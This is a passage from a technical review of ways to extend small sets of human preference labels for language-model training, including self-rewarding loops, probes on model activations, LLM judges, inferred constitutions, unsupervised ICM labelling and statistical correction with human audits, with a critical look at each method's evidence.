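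The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own. GPT-4 tends to pick longer answers, so the test also includes a win rate corrected for length.

| Training of the Mistral model | Preference labels | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 0 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| DPO on the seeds | 2,000 | 7.7% | 9.0% |
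| SPA | 2,000 | 21.1% | 15.4% |
| Zephyr (DPO on the full dataset) | about 60,000 | 10.0% | 11.8% |

SPA outperformed a model trained on thirty times as many labels. With about 480 seed labels and two rounds, it still raised the win rate from 5.5% to 11.3%, and the length-corrected rate from 7.9% to 10.4%. It also did better than the same loop with labels from PairRM, which reached 9.5%. SPA's developers suspect that PairRM fell behind because it stayed fixed while the chatbot's responses drifted from the kind it had learned to judge. The agent that learned Pong from early comparisons had the same problem.

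Response length explains part of SPA's gain over the seed-only model. Correcting for it cuts the gain from 13 points to 6. With Llama 3, SPA raised the ordinary win rate by 9.5 points but the length-corrected rate by only 0.9.

Cui and colleagues, who built UltraFeedback, had GPT-4 rate the responses, although the SPA paper treats these labels as human judgements. GPT-4 models therefore supplied the seed labels and also graded the finished chatbot. The experiment shows that SPA can spread GPT-4's preferences from 2,000 pairs to many more, but it did not test whether SPA would spread the less consistent preferences of a group of people equally well.

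### What a model can achieve by rewarding itself

SPA also tested the loop without seed labels, on a Mistral model already trained to follow instructions. The win rate rose from 6.3% to 9.8%. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the loop itself, and it would be useful to know what the loop does without human judgement to guide it.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version of self-rewarding mathematically. A model writes two responses to a prompt and scores each by the log-probability it assigns to that response. DPO-style training then makes the higher-scoring response more probable, and the new model scores the responses in the next round.

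With unlimited data, each round amounts to raising every probability to a power greater than 1 and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose the power is 2 and a model starts by giving one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. The first answer rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not it is correct.

With limited data, the loop can fail. In the theorems, how often it fails depends mainly on the condition number κ, which is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. κ is 1 for a model that always gives the same response to a given prompt and very large for one that spreads its probability widely. Fu and colleagues show that in a hard case, a single round trained on n examples leaves the model without high confidence in its most likely response on a share of prompts of at least about √(κ/n), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size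 of the set of possible models. One round therefore can't be relied on at all if κ is as large as n.

Repeating the loop overcomes a poor start. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

κ₀ is the initial condition number. The constant c is the lowest probability the model gives to a favourite response over all prompts and rounds. γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the favourite and the runner-up. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with each round, so the starting point soon stops mattering. The first term doesn't shrink with more rounds, but the factor in front of the brackets falls as n grows.

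The proof assumes that the set of models under consideration contains the ideal result of each update, and that c and γ are above zero. The condition on c is easy to meet, but it is hard to get a c large enough for the guarantee to be useful. If the most likely response is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. Then 1/√c is about 194. With 10,000 examples, dividing that by √n gives about 1.9, which is useless as an upper limit on a share of prompts because a share can't exceed 1. The guarantee is stronger for short answers.

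More importantly, the theorem measures success by whether the model becomes confident in its own top response. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are not aimed at fitting "an external true preference". The theorem explains how the loop becomes stable, but gives no reason to expect that it settles on the responses people prefer.

SPA's developers compared scoring responses by raw probability, as in the theorem, with scoring them by the ratio of that probability to the original model's. Over one round, raw probability raised the win rate from 11.9% to 12.4%, while the ratio raised it to 19.6%. The length-corrected rates were closer, at 12.8% for raw probability and 15.1% for the ratio. Fu and colleagues cite other work in which raw probability beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. That may be because a capable model's most probable answer to a reasoning problem is often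 correct, which is less likely to hold for matters of taste.

### A small model as the teacher

One model can label the pool for another to learn from. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) used a small language model with 125 million parameters as the teacher. They trained it with DPO on part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of reply pairs that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used it to label the remaining pairs without a confidence filter. They then trained larger models on those labels and, for comparison, identical models on the human labels for the same pairs.

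A separate, larger reward model scored the results in place of people. With half the dataset, about 50,000 pairs, as seeds, a 1.3-billion-parameter student scored 4.84 with the teacher's labels and 4.63 with human ones. A 13-billion-parameter student scored 6.91 with the teacher's labels and 6.69 with human ones. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of student on 100 prompts, each won about half the time. With only a sixteenth of the dataset, about 6,250 pairs, as seeds, the smaller student scored 4.31 with the teacher's labels and 4.37 with human ones.

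Yet the teacher's labels matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li attribute this to the quality of the human labels. Where the teacher and the annotators disagreed, the scoring model rated the teacher's choice higher 44.3% of the time, and many of these pairs contained two responses of similar quality. The 60.6% match is also close to the 63% agreement between HH-RLHF's own annotators.

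If the human labels were all correct, the teacher's error would be 39.4%, which is too high for the expansion theorem because it needs an error below a third. The labels are noisy, so the teacher's true error may be lower, but we can't tell from its agreement with those labels alone.

Another of Tao and Li's experiments suggests a different reading. They trained a student on the teacher's labels, but only for pairs where the teacher disagreed with the human annotators. The student scored 4.01, compared with about 2.2 before any training and 4.84 when trained on all the teacher's labels. These labels alone therefore produced most of the improvement that the full set did.

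The training procedure probably explains this. Before DPO, each student learned to imitate the responses labelled as better. Even the worse response in a pair is usually an attempt at a helpful reply, so a raw language model improves by imitating either one. The score therefore mostly measures whether the student has learned to reply like an assistant, and only partly whether it has learned which replies people prefer.

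The results with different amounts of seed data are also a little odd. Fewer seeds leave a larger pool, and the comparison student gets human labels for the whole pool. It scored 4.63 with 50,000 human labels but 4.37 with about 94,000. If more human labels can lower the score by 0.26, the teacher's lead of 0.21 in the main comparison is weak evidence that its labels are better than human ones. The evidence is stronger that the two kinds of label are about equally useful for this purpose, although earlier work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which measured accuracy instead, found a clear gap.

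### A threshold for single responses

All these methods need pairs of responses. SSPO, a method from Lee and colleagues, instead labels single responses as winning or losing by comparing each one's score with a threshold.

The score is the average log-probability per token that the model in training gives to the response, times a constant. The threshold comes from the scores of the seed pairs. Let p_w(r) be the distribution of scores among winning responses and p_l(r) the distribution among losing ones, and let π_w and π_l be the expected shares of winning and losing responses. A threshold δ mislabels the winners below it and the losers above it, so the total error is

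R(δ) = π_w × (share of winners below δ) + π_l × (share of losers above δ)

Raising the threshold by a tiny amount adds errors in proportion to π_w p_w(δ) and removes errors in proportion to π_l p_l(δ). At the best threshold the two balance:

π_w p_w(δ) = π_l p_l(δ)

If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread and the two shares are equal, the best threshold is halfway between the two averages. When the averages are 2 standard deviations apart, the threshold is 1 standard deviation from each, and about 16% of responses fall on the wrong side. When the averages are 1 standard deviation apart, about 31% do.

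Lee and colleagues present a theorem that a threshold exists which separates winners from losers with high probability. It assumes that the winners' average score μ_w is higher than the losers' average μ_l, and that the tails of both distributions fall off at least as fast as those of a bell curve, with spreads σ_w and σ_l. Suppose the threshold lies t₁ above the losers' average and t₂ below the winners' average. The chance that a given loser scores above it is then at most exp(−t₁²/2σ_l²), and the chance that a given winner scores below it is at most exp(−t₂²/2σ_w²). Adding these up over n pairs gives a limit on the chance of any error at all, so the theorem requires

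n × [exp(−t₁²/2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂²/2σ_w²)] ≤ α

where α is the failure probability that a developer will accept.

This condition is very demanding. With 100 pairs, equal spreads and α = 5%, t₁ and t₂ should be equal by symmetry, so 200 × exp(−t²/2σ²) must be at most 0.05. This requires a t of about 4.07σ, which puts the two averages about 8.1 standard deviations apart. With 611 pairs, the number in SSPO's smaller experiment, the distance rises to 9.0 because more pairs give more chances for an error. If the scores were that far apart, the model would almost never confuse a good response with a bad one, and there would be little left to learn.

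The theorem also covers only the seed pairs. It doesn't show that the threshold works on the pool, where SSPO uses it.

In reply, Lee and colleagues describe the theorem as a "conceptual foundation" for the case in which the model has learned to tell responses apart by a wide enough margin. The threshold SSPO uses in practice doesn't rely on the theorem. In each batch of training data, SSPO estimates the two score distributions by placing a small bell curve on every seed score and adding the curves up, then searches for the threshold with the lowest estimated error. It averages this threshold with earlier ones to keep the value steady. Training also starts with all the weight on the seed pairs and gradually shifts towards the pseudo-labels, so the two sets of scores have moved further apart by the time the pseudo-labels carry much weight.

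This answers the complaint about the 8.1 standard deviations, since a threshold with a 16% error rate can still be useful, but it's still unclear whether one threshold can work for every prompt. The loss on the seed pairs depends only on the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't put the scores of different prompts on a common scale. A wrong answer to a simple factual question may score high because its words are very predictable, while an excellent poem may score low. SSPO would then label the wrong answer as winning and the poem as losing.

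Lee and colleagues tested the method in a toy experiment where this difficulty doesn't arise. They gave a small model lists of ten words and counted the shortest word in each list as better than the longest. Short words are better in every list, so a common threshold makes sense. With 10 labelled pairs and 1,000 unpaired examples, SSPO chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO. With 100 pairs the figures were 96% and 85%, and with 10,000 pairs the advantage disappeared.

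When Lee and colleagues swapped the labels on half of the 10 pairs, SSPO still reached 76% accuracy. They take this as a sign of robustness, but labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, on average, about which word is better. The accuracy must have come from something else, such as the model, the unpaired examples, a lucky draw of pairs or the choice of training settings.

### How much the pseudo-labels add

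The main experiment used 611 preference pairs, 1% of UltraFeedback, and about 20,800 single responses from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 models scored all the results. With Mistral, SSPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO reached 17.0% with the same pairs, and SPA, the best of the competing methods, reached 19.1% with ten times as many. SSPO's advantage was smaller with Llama 3, where it reached about 15% with 1% of the pairs, while one competing method reached 16.7% with 10%.

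But most of the competing methods did not train on the UltraChat responses, so the comparison mixes the effect of the pseudo-labels with the effect of the extra text. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues trained Mistral with DPO on the same 611 pairs while also training it to imitate all the UltraChat responses, good or bad. This reached 26.5%, only 0.2 points below SSPO. With 6,113 pairs, it reached 29.5% and SSPO reached 30.0%.

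SSPO's 0.2-point lead could easily be chance, because a win rate near 26% on 805 prompts has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points. Lee and colleagues credit the lead to SSPO's ability to tell winning responses from losing ones. But nearly all of the 9.7-point improvement over DPO came with the extra text, whether or not that text was labelled. In one of their examples, the SSPO model explained how to sew a button on a shirt in a numbered list of steps, much like an UltraChat response on the same subject. A model could learn that format by imitation alone, so it makes sense for a developer who already has 20,000 good responses to try imitation first.

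## The case for relying on what a pretrained model already knows

Before preference training, a language model has learned to predict a vast amount of text in which people praise, criticise and correct things. Researchers who hold the third view infer that the model already represents much of what separates a good response from a bad one. Human feedback then only needs to identify which part of the model's knowledge is relevant, which should take far fewer judgements than teaching the preference from scratch.

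People can use a few labelled examples or a short list of written rules to show a pretrained model what they want. A more radical method uses neither and searches for the set of labels that fits together best according to the model.

### Labelling with a probe

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Galatolo and Beloucif compared the activations for chosen and rejected responses in several preference datasets. The two groups overlapped heavily, but their averages clearly differed, even in models that had received no preference training. This difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels. Memorised labels are an unlikely explanation, because Llama 2 showed the same pattern on Nectar, a dataset released four months after the model.

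Their labelling method uses this gap in four steps:

1. Collect at most 500 seed pairs. For each pair, run the model on the prompt followed by the chosen response, and record the activations h⁺ of the last token at a layer near the middle of the network. Do the same with the rejected response to get h⁻.
2. Train a linear probe f(h) = σ(Wh + b), where W holds one weight for each number in h and b is a constant. Training minimises −Σ [log f(h⁺) + log(1 − f(h⁻))], which pushes the output towards 1 for chosen responses and towards 0 for rejected ones.
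3. For each pair in the unlabelled pool, compute p_a = f(h_a) and p_b = f(h_b). The response with the higher value becomes the pseudo-winner.
4. Train the language model on up to 50,000 of these pairs with DPO or a similar method.

Fitting the probe takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

Because σ is increasing, p_a is higher than p_b exactly when W(h_a − h_b) is positive. The constant b cancels, as does anything the two sets of activations share, such as the topic. The method therefore treats two pairs as alike if the differences between their responses' activations point in similar directions.

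Because the probe compares responses to the same prompt, it also avoids SSPO's problem of finding one threshold that suits every prompt. Galatolo and Beloucif found that accuracy was 5 to 15 points lower when the probe labeled single responses. They also found that the probe's confidence was a poor guide to which labels were right. Discarding uncertain pairs barely improved the labels, so they kept every pair.

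### How accurate the probe is

The table gives label accuracy for probes on three models before preference training.

| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 62.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5% | 60.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7% | 62.1% | 75.3% |

The probe's accuracy depends much more on the dataset than on the model. Of the three datasets, only HH-RLHF contains human judgements, since GPT-4 labelled the other two. The high scores on Nectar therefore show that a probe can recover GPT-4's rankings. The evidence about human judgements comes from HH-RLHF, where the probe is right about 60% of the time.

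A separate experiment, reported in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), supports that figure. It tested a linear probe on a different kind of model, and the probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out HH-RLHF pairs. A classifier given only the differences in length and overall activation size reached 52.9%, so the probe used more than length. Some of the probe's disagreement with the annotators arises because annotators often disagree with each other.

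Galatolo and Beloucif also asked whether a simpler approach would do as well. They instructed models to say which response was better, using a written rubric and no probe:

| Model as judge | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.2% | 71.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.2% | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.7% | 54.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
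| Qwen 3 0.6B | 49.6% | 50.2% | 49.8% |

The smallest models did no better than chance when prompted to judge preferences, although a probe could detect a preference signal in the activations of one of them, Qwen 3 0.6B, on all three datasets. Optimising the prompt automatically hardly helped. Larger models make better judges, and Gemma's prompted judgements beat its probe by 7 points on Nectar. But none of the judges did meaningfully better than chance on HH-RLHF.

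The other alternative was to fine-tune a classifier on the same 500 seed labels, which adjusts many more weights than a probe has. With Qwen 3 0.6B, the classifier scored 56.5% on HH-RLHF, 57.2% on UltraFeedback and 85.5% on Nectar. Galatolo and Beloucif stress that the probe scored higher on two of the three datasets. However, its lead on HH-RLHF was only 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error, and it scored 10 points lower on Nectar. The classifier averaged 66.4% and the probe 65.0%, so the case for the probe rests more on how little compute it needs than on its accuracy.

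### The equal-budget trial

Label accuracy matters only if the labels produce a better chatbot, so Galatolo and Beloucif tested two ways of using the same 500 human labels from HH-RLHF. They trained one language model directly on those pairs with DPO. For the other, they trained a probe on the 500 labels, used it to label 50,000 pairs, and ran DPO on those. An LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, then compared the two models' responses to 500 prompts.

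| Model | Probe method wins | Ties | Direct training wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0% | 24.4% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0% | 24.4% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 28.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 35.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6% | 42.0% | 30.4% |

The probe method came out ahead on four of the five models. It failed on the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, and Galatolo and Beloucif suspect that such a small model is more easily thrown off by wrong labels. With 500 prompts, though, a gap of less than about 7 points could easily be chance. By that standard, the method clearly won on two models, with leads of 18 and 11 points, and roughly drew on the other three. (The paper's text gives its largest lead as 11.2 points, which doesn't match its own table.)

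In a further test, Galatolo and Beloucif kept the probe's budget at 500 labels and gave direct training more. With Gemma, direct training had overtaken the probe by the time it had 1,000 labels. With the other four models, it did so somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500. This saving is useful for a project that can't collect another thousand judgements, but it is well short of replacing 50,000 human labels. Galatolo and Beloucif also ran a comparison with 50,000 human labels, and its outcome depended heavily on the training algorithm.

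Galatolo and Beloucif used an LLM judge to pick the winners, which they acknowledge is in tension with their argument for probes, that LLM judges have preferences of their own. Four human annotators compared 250 pairs of responses and broadly agreed with the judge, but none of those pairs came from the equal-budget trial.

### Writing the preference down

A person who can say what they want may not need to label examples at all. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, trained an assistant to be less harmful with a short list of written principles and no human labels for harm. In the first stage, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, and then trained on the rewritten versions. The second stage made preference pairs:

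1. The assistant writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A language model receives the prompt, both responses and one of the principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response.
3. Its probabilities for answering "A" and "B" become the label. If it gives A 80% and B 20%, the pair counts as an 80% preference for A.
4. Developers train a reward model on these labels and then proceed as in RLHF.

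Human labels still taught the assistant to be helpful. The general name for training on preferences that a language model supplies is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The labelling model may receive a long constitution, a one-line rubric, or just a request to pick the better response. Developers can change the goal by editing this text and running the labeller again, without collecting new human labels.

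This approach treats two cases as alike when the same rule applies to them, however different they look. A rule against dangerous advice, for example, covers both a recipe and a letter. The rule can also separate cases that look almost identical, such as the two sentences about combining medicines that an embedding would place side by side. This works only if the labelling model can identify the false sentence. The rule doesn't contain the medical facts needed to do that, so they have to come from the model's earlier training.

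### How well LLM judges agree with people

Early evidence was encouraging. In a 2023 study by Zheng, strong LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). Newer studies cover more specialised tasks. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested a judge on the helpfulness of answers about engineering and cooking. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) tested one on the quality of arguments, and *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested one on help with scientific research.

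| Task | Judge | Judge agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering answers | GPT-5 nano | 62–78% | 69.3% |
| Cooking answers | GPT-5 nano | 62–80% | 77.2% |
| Argument quality | one LLM judge | 72.0% (majority vote) | 56.0% |
| Research help | GPT-5 Thinking | 75.3% (majority of three experts) | – |
| Research help | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% (majority of three experts) | – |
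| Research help | Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% (majority of three experts) | – |

On argument quality, the 16-point gap between the judge and people overstates the judge's lead. The judge's score is its agreement with a majority, which is steadier than any individual, while the human score is people's agreement with each other. If all the comparisons were equally hard, people who agree with each other 56% of the time would each match the majority about 67% of the time, and the judge's lead over a typical person would be about 5 points.

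Raw percentages can mislead in another way. GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts almost equally often, but their scores on Cohen's kappa were 0.44 and 0.27. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement for GPT-5 Thinking and 64% for Gemini. Chance agreement rises when a judge and the experts both favour the same side of the comparison, so more of Gemini's matches would be expected by chance.

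LLM judges tend to agree with people less on tasks where people agree less among themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 published studies in which people had classified texts, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. In the half of the studies with more reliable human labels, agreement among people averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest language model had agreement with people of 0.47–0.64. In the other half, agreement among people fell to 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people fell to 0.29–0.44. On emotional support, *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 between two LLM judges and the average of two experts. The experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.80 on whether a reply soothes to 0.40 on whether it endorses what the user says.

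So a judge can often stand in for one more annotator, but that may still not be good enough. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied labels for evaluative language and concluded that neither people nor models agreed well enough to train a classifier. It recommends checking LLM labels afresh for every task. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) cites an earlier study on 20 datasets that found large differences between models, properties judged and types of data, and gave similar advice.

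Adding more judges doesn't reliably help. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, with ties allowed. A majority vote of eight untrained judges scored 47.9% and 50.4% on the paper's two measures of accuracy, while a single small judge trained on human preferences scored 50.5% and 55.8%. Models that have learned from similar data can share the same misconception, and a majority vote doesn't correct it.

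### Inferring the rules from labelled pairs

People often recognise a better response without being able to say what makes it better. In such cases a program can look for rules that explain their choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, define the task as finding the constitution c, a list of at most n rules, that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

Here p_o is the set of original labels and p_M(c) is the set of labels that a model M produces when it follows c. Their algorithm has five steps:

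1. Show a language model one labelled pair at a time and ask for rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group rules that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one rule from each group.
4. Have the model apply every remaining rule to the labelled pairs. Each rule votes for the first response, votes for the second, or doesn't apply.
5. Discard rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or do more harm than good. Rank the others by right votes minus wrong votes, and keep the top few.

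For example, a rule that is right on 26 pairs and wrong on 14 scores 12. An LLM judge can then follow the finished list to label the pool.

Findeis and colleagues tested whether inferred rules could overcome a judge's own preferences. They reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people had labelled each pair of responses. Without rules, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With rules inferred from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on 65 new pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same rules, so the method needs a model that can follow rules that contradict its own preferences.

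This test is less demanding than it looks, because reversing every one of GPT-4o's default answers would score 73%, higher than the inferred rules did. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary rules may push the model into an "opposite persona" that reverses its judgements even where no rule applies. A separate experiment avoids this problem by using three arbitrary preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. From 30 labelled pairs, the algorithm found rules that reproduced 87% of the labels, though the researchers measured this on the same 30 pairs. When they picked rules at random instead of testing them, agreement fell to 52%.

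The experiment closest to spreading labels used HH-RLHF. From 100 labelled pairs, the algorithm inferred rules for labelling 1,000 new ones, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The judge did better with these rules than with its defaults both times, but rules from one set did not carry over to the other. The two goals often conflict, because refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful. This may partly explain why the judges that Galatolo and Beloucif tested scored at chance on HH-RLHF, since a single rubric that suits one kind of pair can mislabel the other.

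A list of rules still leaves many decisions to the model that applies it. If one rule favours brevity and another favours detail, the list doesn't show which should take priority. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using six models and three datasets. Judges following inferred rules reproduced about 65% of people's held-out labels. The judges' overall verdicts matched a simple majority vote of the same rules only 73% of the time.

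Different models also interpreted the same rule differently. When two models both judged that a rule applied, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time. When a single model read the rule twice, its answers matched 81% of the time, so randomness explains much of the disagreement but not all of it. Rewriting the weaker rules using examples where they had failed brought the majority vote almost level with the judge, but did little to make different models interpret a rule the same way.

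### Labels without any human judgements

If a pretrained model already contains the concept of a helpful response, even a few seed labels might be unnecessary. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which chooses labels by how well they fit together.

ICM gives each possible set of labels D a score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

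P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each case x_i with label y_i, the model receives all the other cases with their labels and gives a probability for y_i. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is high if the labels follow a pattern the model can recognise. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling A as better than B and also B as better than A. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

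Without I(D), the program could often get a high score by giving every case the same label. Wen and colleagues illustrate the full score with four statements. Two of them compare lying with honesty, each calling a different one more harmless. The other two do the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. It is logically consistent to call the honest option more harmless in both comparisons, but also to call lying and cheating more harmless. The choice between these labellings therefore has to depend on what the model has already learned about harm, which fits the first.

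Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few cases, usually eight.
2. Pick another case, or revisit an old one, and choose the label that the model finds most probable given the current labels.
3. Fix any contradictions this creates by trying the consistent alternatives and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by an amount d, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d/T).
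5. Lower the "temperature" T and return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early stops the search from settling too soon. T starts at 10, so the program accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 points about 61% of the time. By the thousandth step, T has fallen to about 1.3 and the program accepts the same change only 2% of the time. In a small test, ICM needed between two and four steps per case. It also performed fairly well when Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong.

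They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on ICM's labels and compared them with the same models trained on labels from other sources:

| Task | ICM's labels | Benchmark's correct labels | Human annotators' labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| Choosing the better response | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |
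| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% |

The first two tasks and the last have correct answers, and ICM came within about a point of a model trained on those answers. People guessed the blogger's gender correctly only 60% of the time, so the model had learned something there that annotators could not have taught it. The results seemed so good that Wen and colleagues checked them by deleting the labels from their data files and running the method again. A co-author also reproduced the findings with different code.

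Only the third task concerns preferences. Each human training label came from one person, while the test used the majority opinion of four. ICM's 2.5-point lead therefore shows that its labels were more useful than one person's noisy choices for predicting a group's opinion, but not that the model understands helpfulness better than people do.

### An assistant trained on labels from its own base model

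Wen and colleagues then used ICM with a commercial-scale model, the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, to label 5,000 pairs of responses. The pairs were too long for the model to read all at once, so the researchers modified ICM to split them into groups, train the model on all the groups but one, relabel the remaining group, and repeat this for each group in turn. They trained a reward model on the finished labels and used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's own high-quality human labels.

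The reward model for Claude 4 Opus, a larger model, graded both assistants, and on average they scored about the same. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. It also improved faster during training.

This is the most impressive result for the view that human input only needs to draw out what a pretrained model already knows, but it compared two sources of labels for only one stage of training. People still wrote the instruction to prefer the more helpful, harmless and honest response, and the grader was a production reward model, not a panel of users.

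Tests of the reward models themselves gave more mixed results. On RewardBench, which has known answers, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on ICM's 5,000 labels averaged 79%, 6 points higher than when it was trained on 512 human labels. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's lead was 15 points. But Claude 4 Sonnet did better with 5,000 human labels than with ICM's. Human labels made the largest difference on two difficult sets of questions, where the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 of them reached 66% and most of the other reward models were close to guessing. A developer with only a few hundred human labels therefore has more reason to try ICM than one with several thousand.

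### Whose preferences do the labels express?

The main objection to all these methods is that a model's labels may reflect its training instead of the views of the people who gave the seed labels. If an annotator at a clinic wants short, blunt answers but the model has learned to favor long, polite ones, the labels attributed to the annotator would favor long, polite answers.

As an extreme example, Wen and colleagues imagined a person who likes any poem that mentions the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one did, and used ICM to label the better poem in each pair. ICM did no better than guessing. This person's taste couldn't be inferred from what the model had learned about good poems in general, and ICM had no seeds to learn it from.

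Human seeds or rules reduce the problem but may not remove it. Clifford and colleagues argue that when rules are vague or conflict, an LLM judge fills the gaps with its own background preferences, and that some of its accuracy comes from those preferences rather than the rules. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also notes that judges favour text they generated themselves. ICM's success may also come partly from the model's own preferences. Models trained on its labels did better than models trained on labels with the same number of errors placed at random, and Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding. Such labels are easier for the model to learn, but that isn't evidence that they match what any particular person wants.

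Supporters of probes reasonably reply that a probe has no built-in ranking of responses, and that the seed labels alone determine its direction. Reversing every seed label would change the sign of W and b and so reverse every pseudo-label. Galatolo and Beloucif add that a probe can be used on a model from before its preference training. This matters because in PRISM, a dataset of culturally diverse preferences, they found a gap between chosen and rejected responses that later training had mostly erased.

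The argument for rules is that people can read them. In three of six runs on the original AlpacaEval labels, the algorithm of Findeis and colleagues produced rules that favoured wordy or repetitive responses. A developer who sees such a rule can delete it before labelling the pool, whereas the same bias would be much harder to find and remove in a reward model's weights. Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles, let ICM decide which responses follow them, and check that the model has interpreted the principles as intended.

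These replies answer the objection that the seeds make no real difference, but how the seeds generalise still depends on the model. If the clinic's 500 preferred answers are all short and free of jargon, the seeds can't show which quality matters. A probe will rely more on whichever quality the activations represent more strongly. If that is length, it will score a short answer full of jargon above a longer one in plain English.

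The developer can check whether the seed labels help by holding some of them back as a test set. On this set, the developer compares the accuracy of labels made with the remaining seeds with the accuracy of the same model judging without seeds. If the two accuracies are equal, there is no sign that the seeds improved the labels. With 100 held-back labels, though, each accuracy estimate has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points, as large as many of the differences between methods. A reliable check needs several hundred human judgements, which may be a small project's whole budget.

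## The case for correcting machine-assigned labels with targeted human ones

Supporters of the fourth view argue that checking a machine's labels against people's may be the best use of a small project's labelling budget. Pseudo-labels are cheap but have an unknown bias, like a kitchen scale that reads a few grams too heavy. Weighing a few objects of known weight reveals an error that weighing more flour would not. Supporters use human labels to measure the machine's bias and subtract it, or to replace the machine's labels where they are most likely to be wrong.

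### Correcting an average with an audit

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer model A's responses to model B's. An LLM judge compares 20,000 pairs of responses and picks A in 62% of them. People label another 200 pairs, drawn at random from the same source. On those 200, the judge picks A 60% of the time, and people pick A 54% of the time.

On the audited pairs, the judge overstated A's share by 6 points. If it did the same everywhere, the true figure is 62 − 6 = 56%. This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a general form in *ABC-Align*, which for an average amounts to

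estimate = people's average on the audit + λ × (judge's average on the pool − judge's average on the audit)

With λ = 1, the estimate is 54 + (62 − 60) = 56%. With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the judge. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is, because the bracketed term is the difference between the judge's results on two random samples from the same source, which averages zero.

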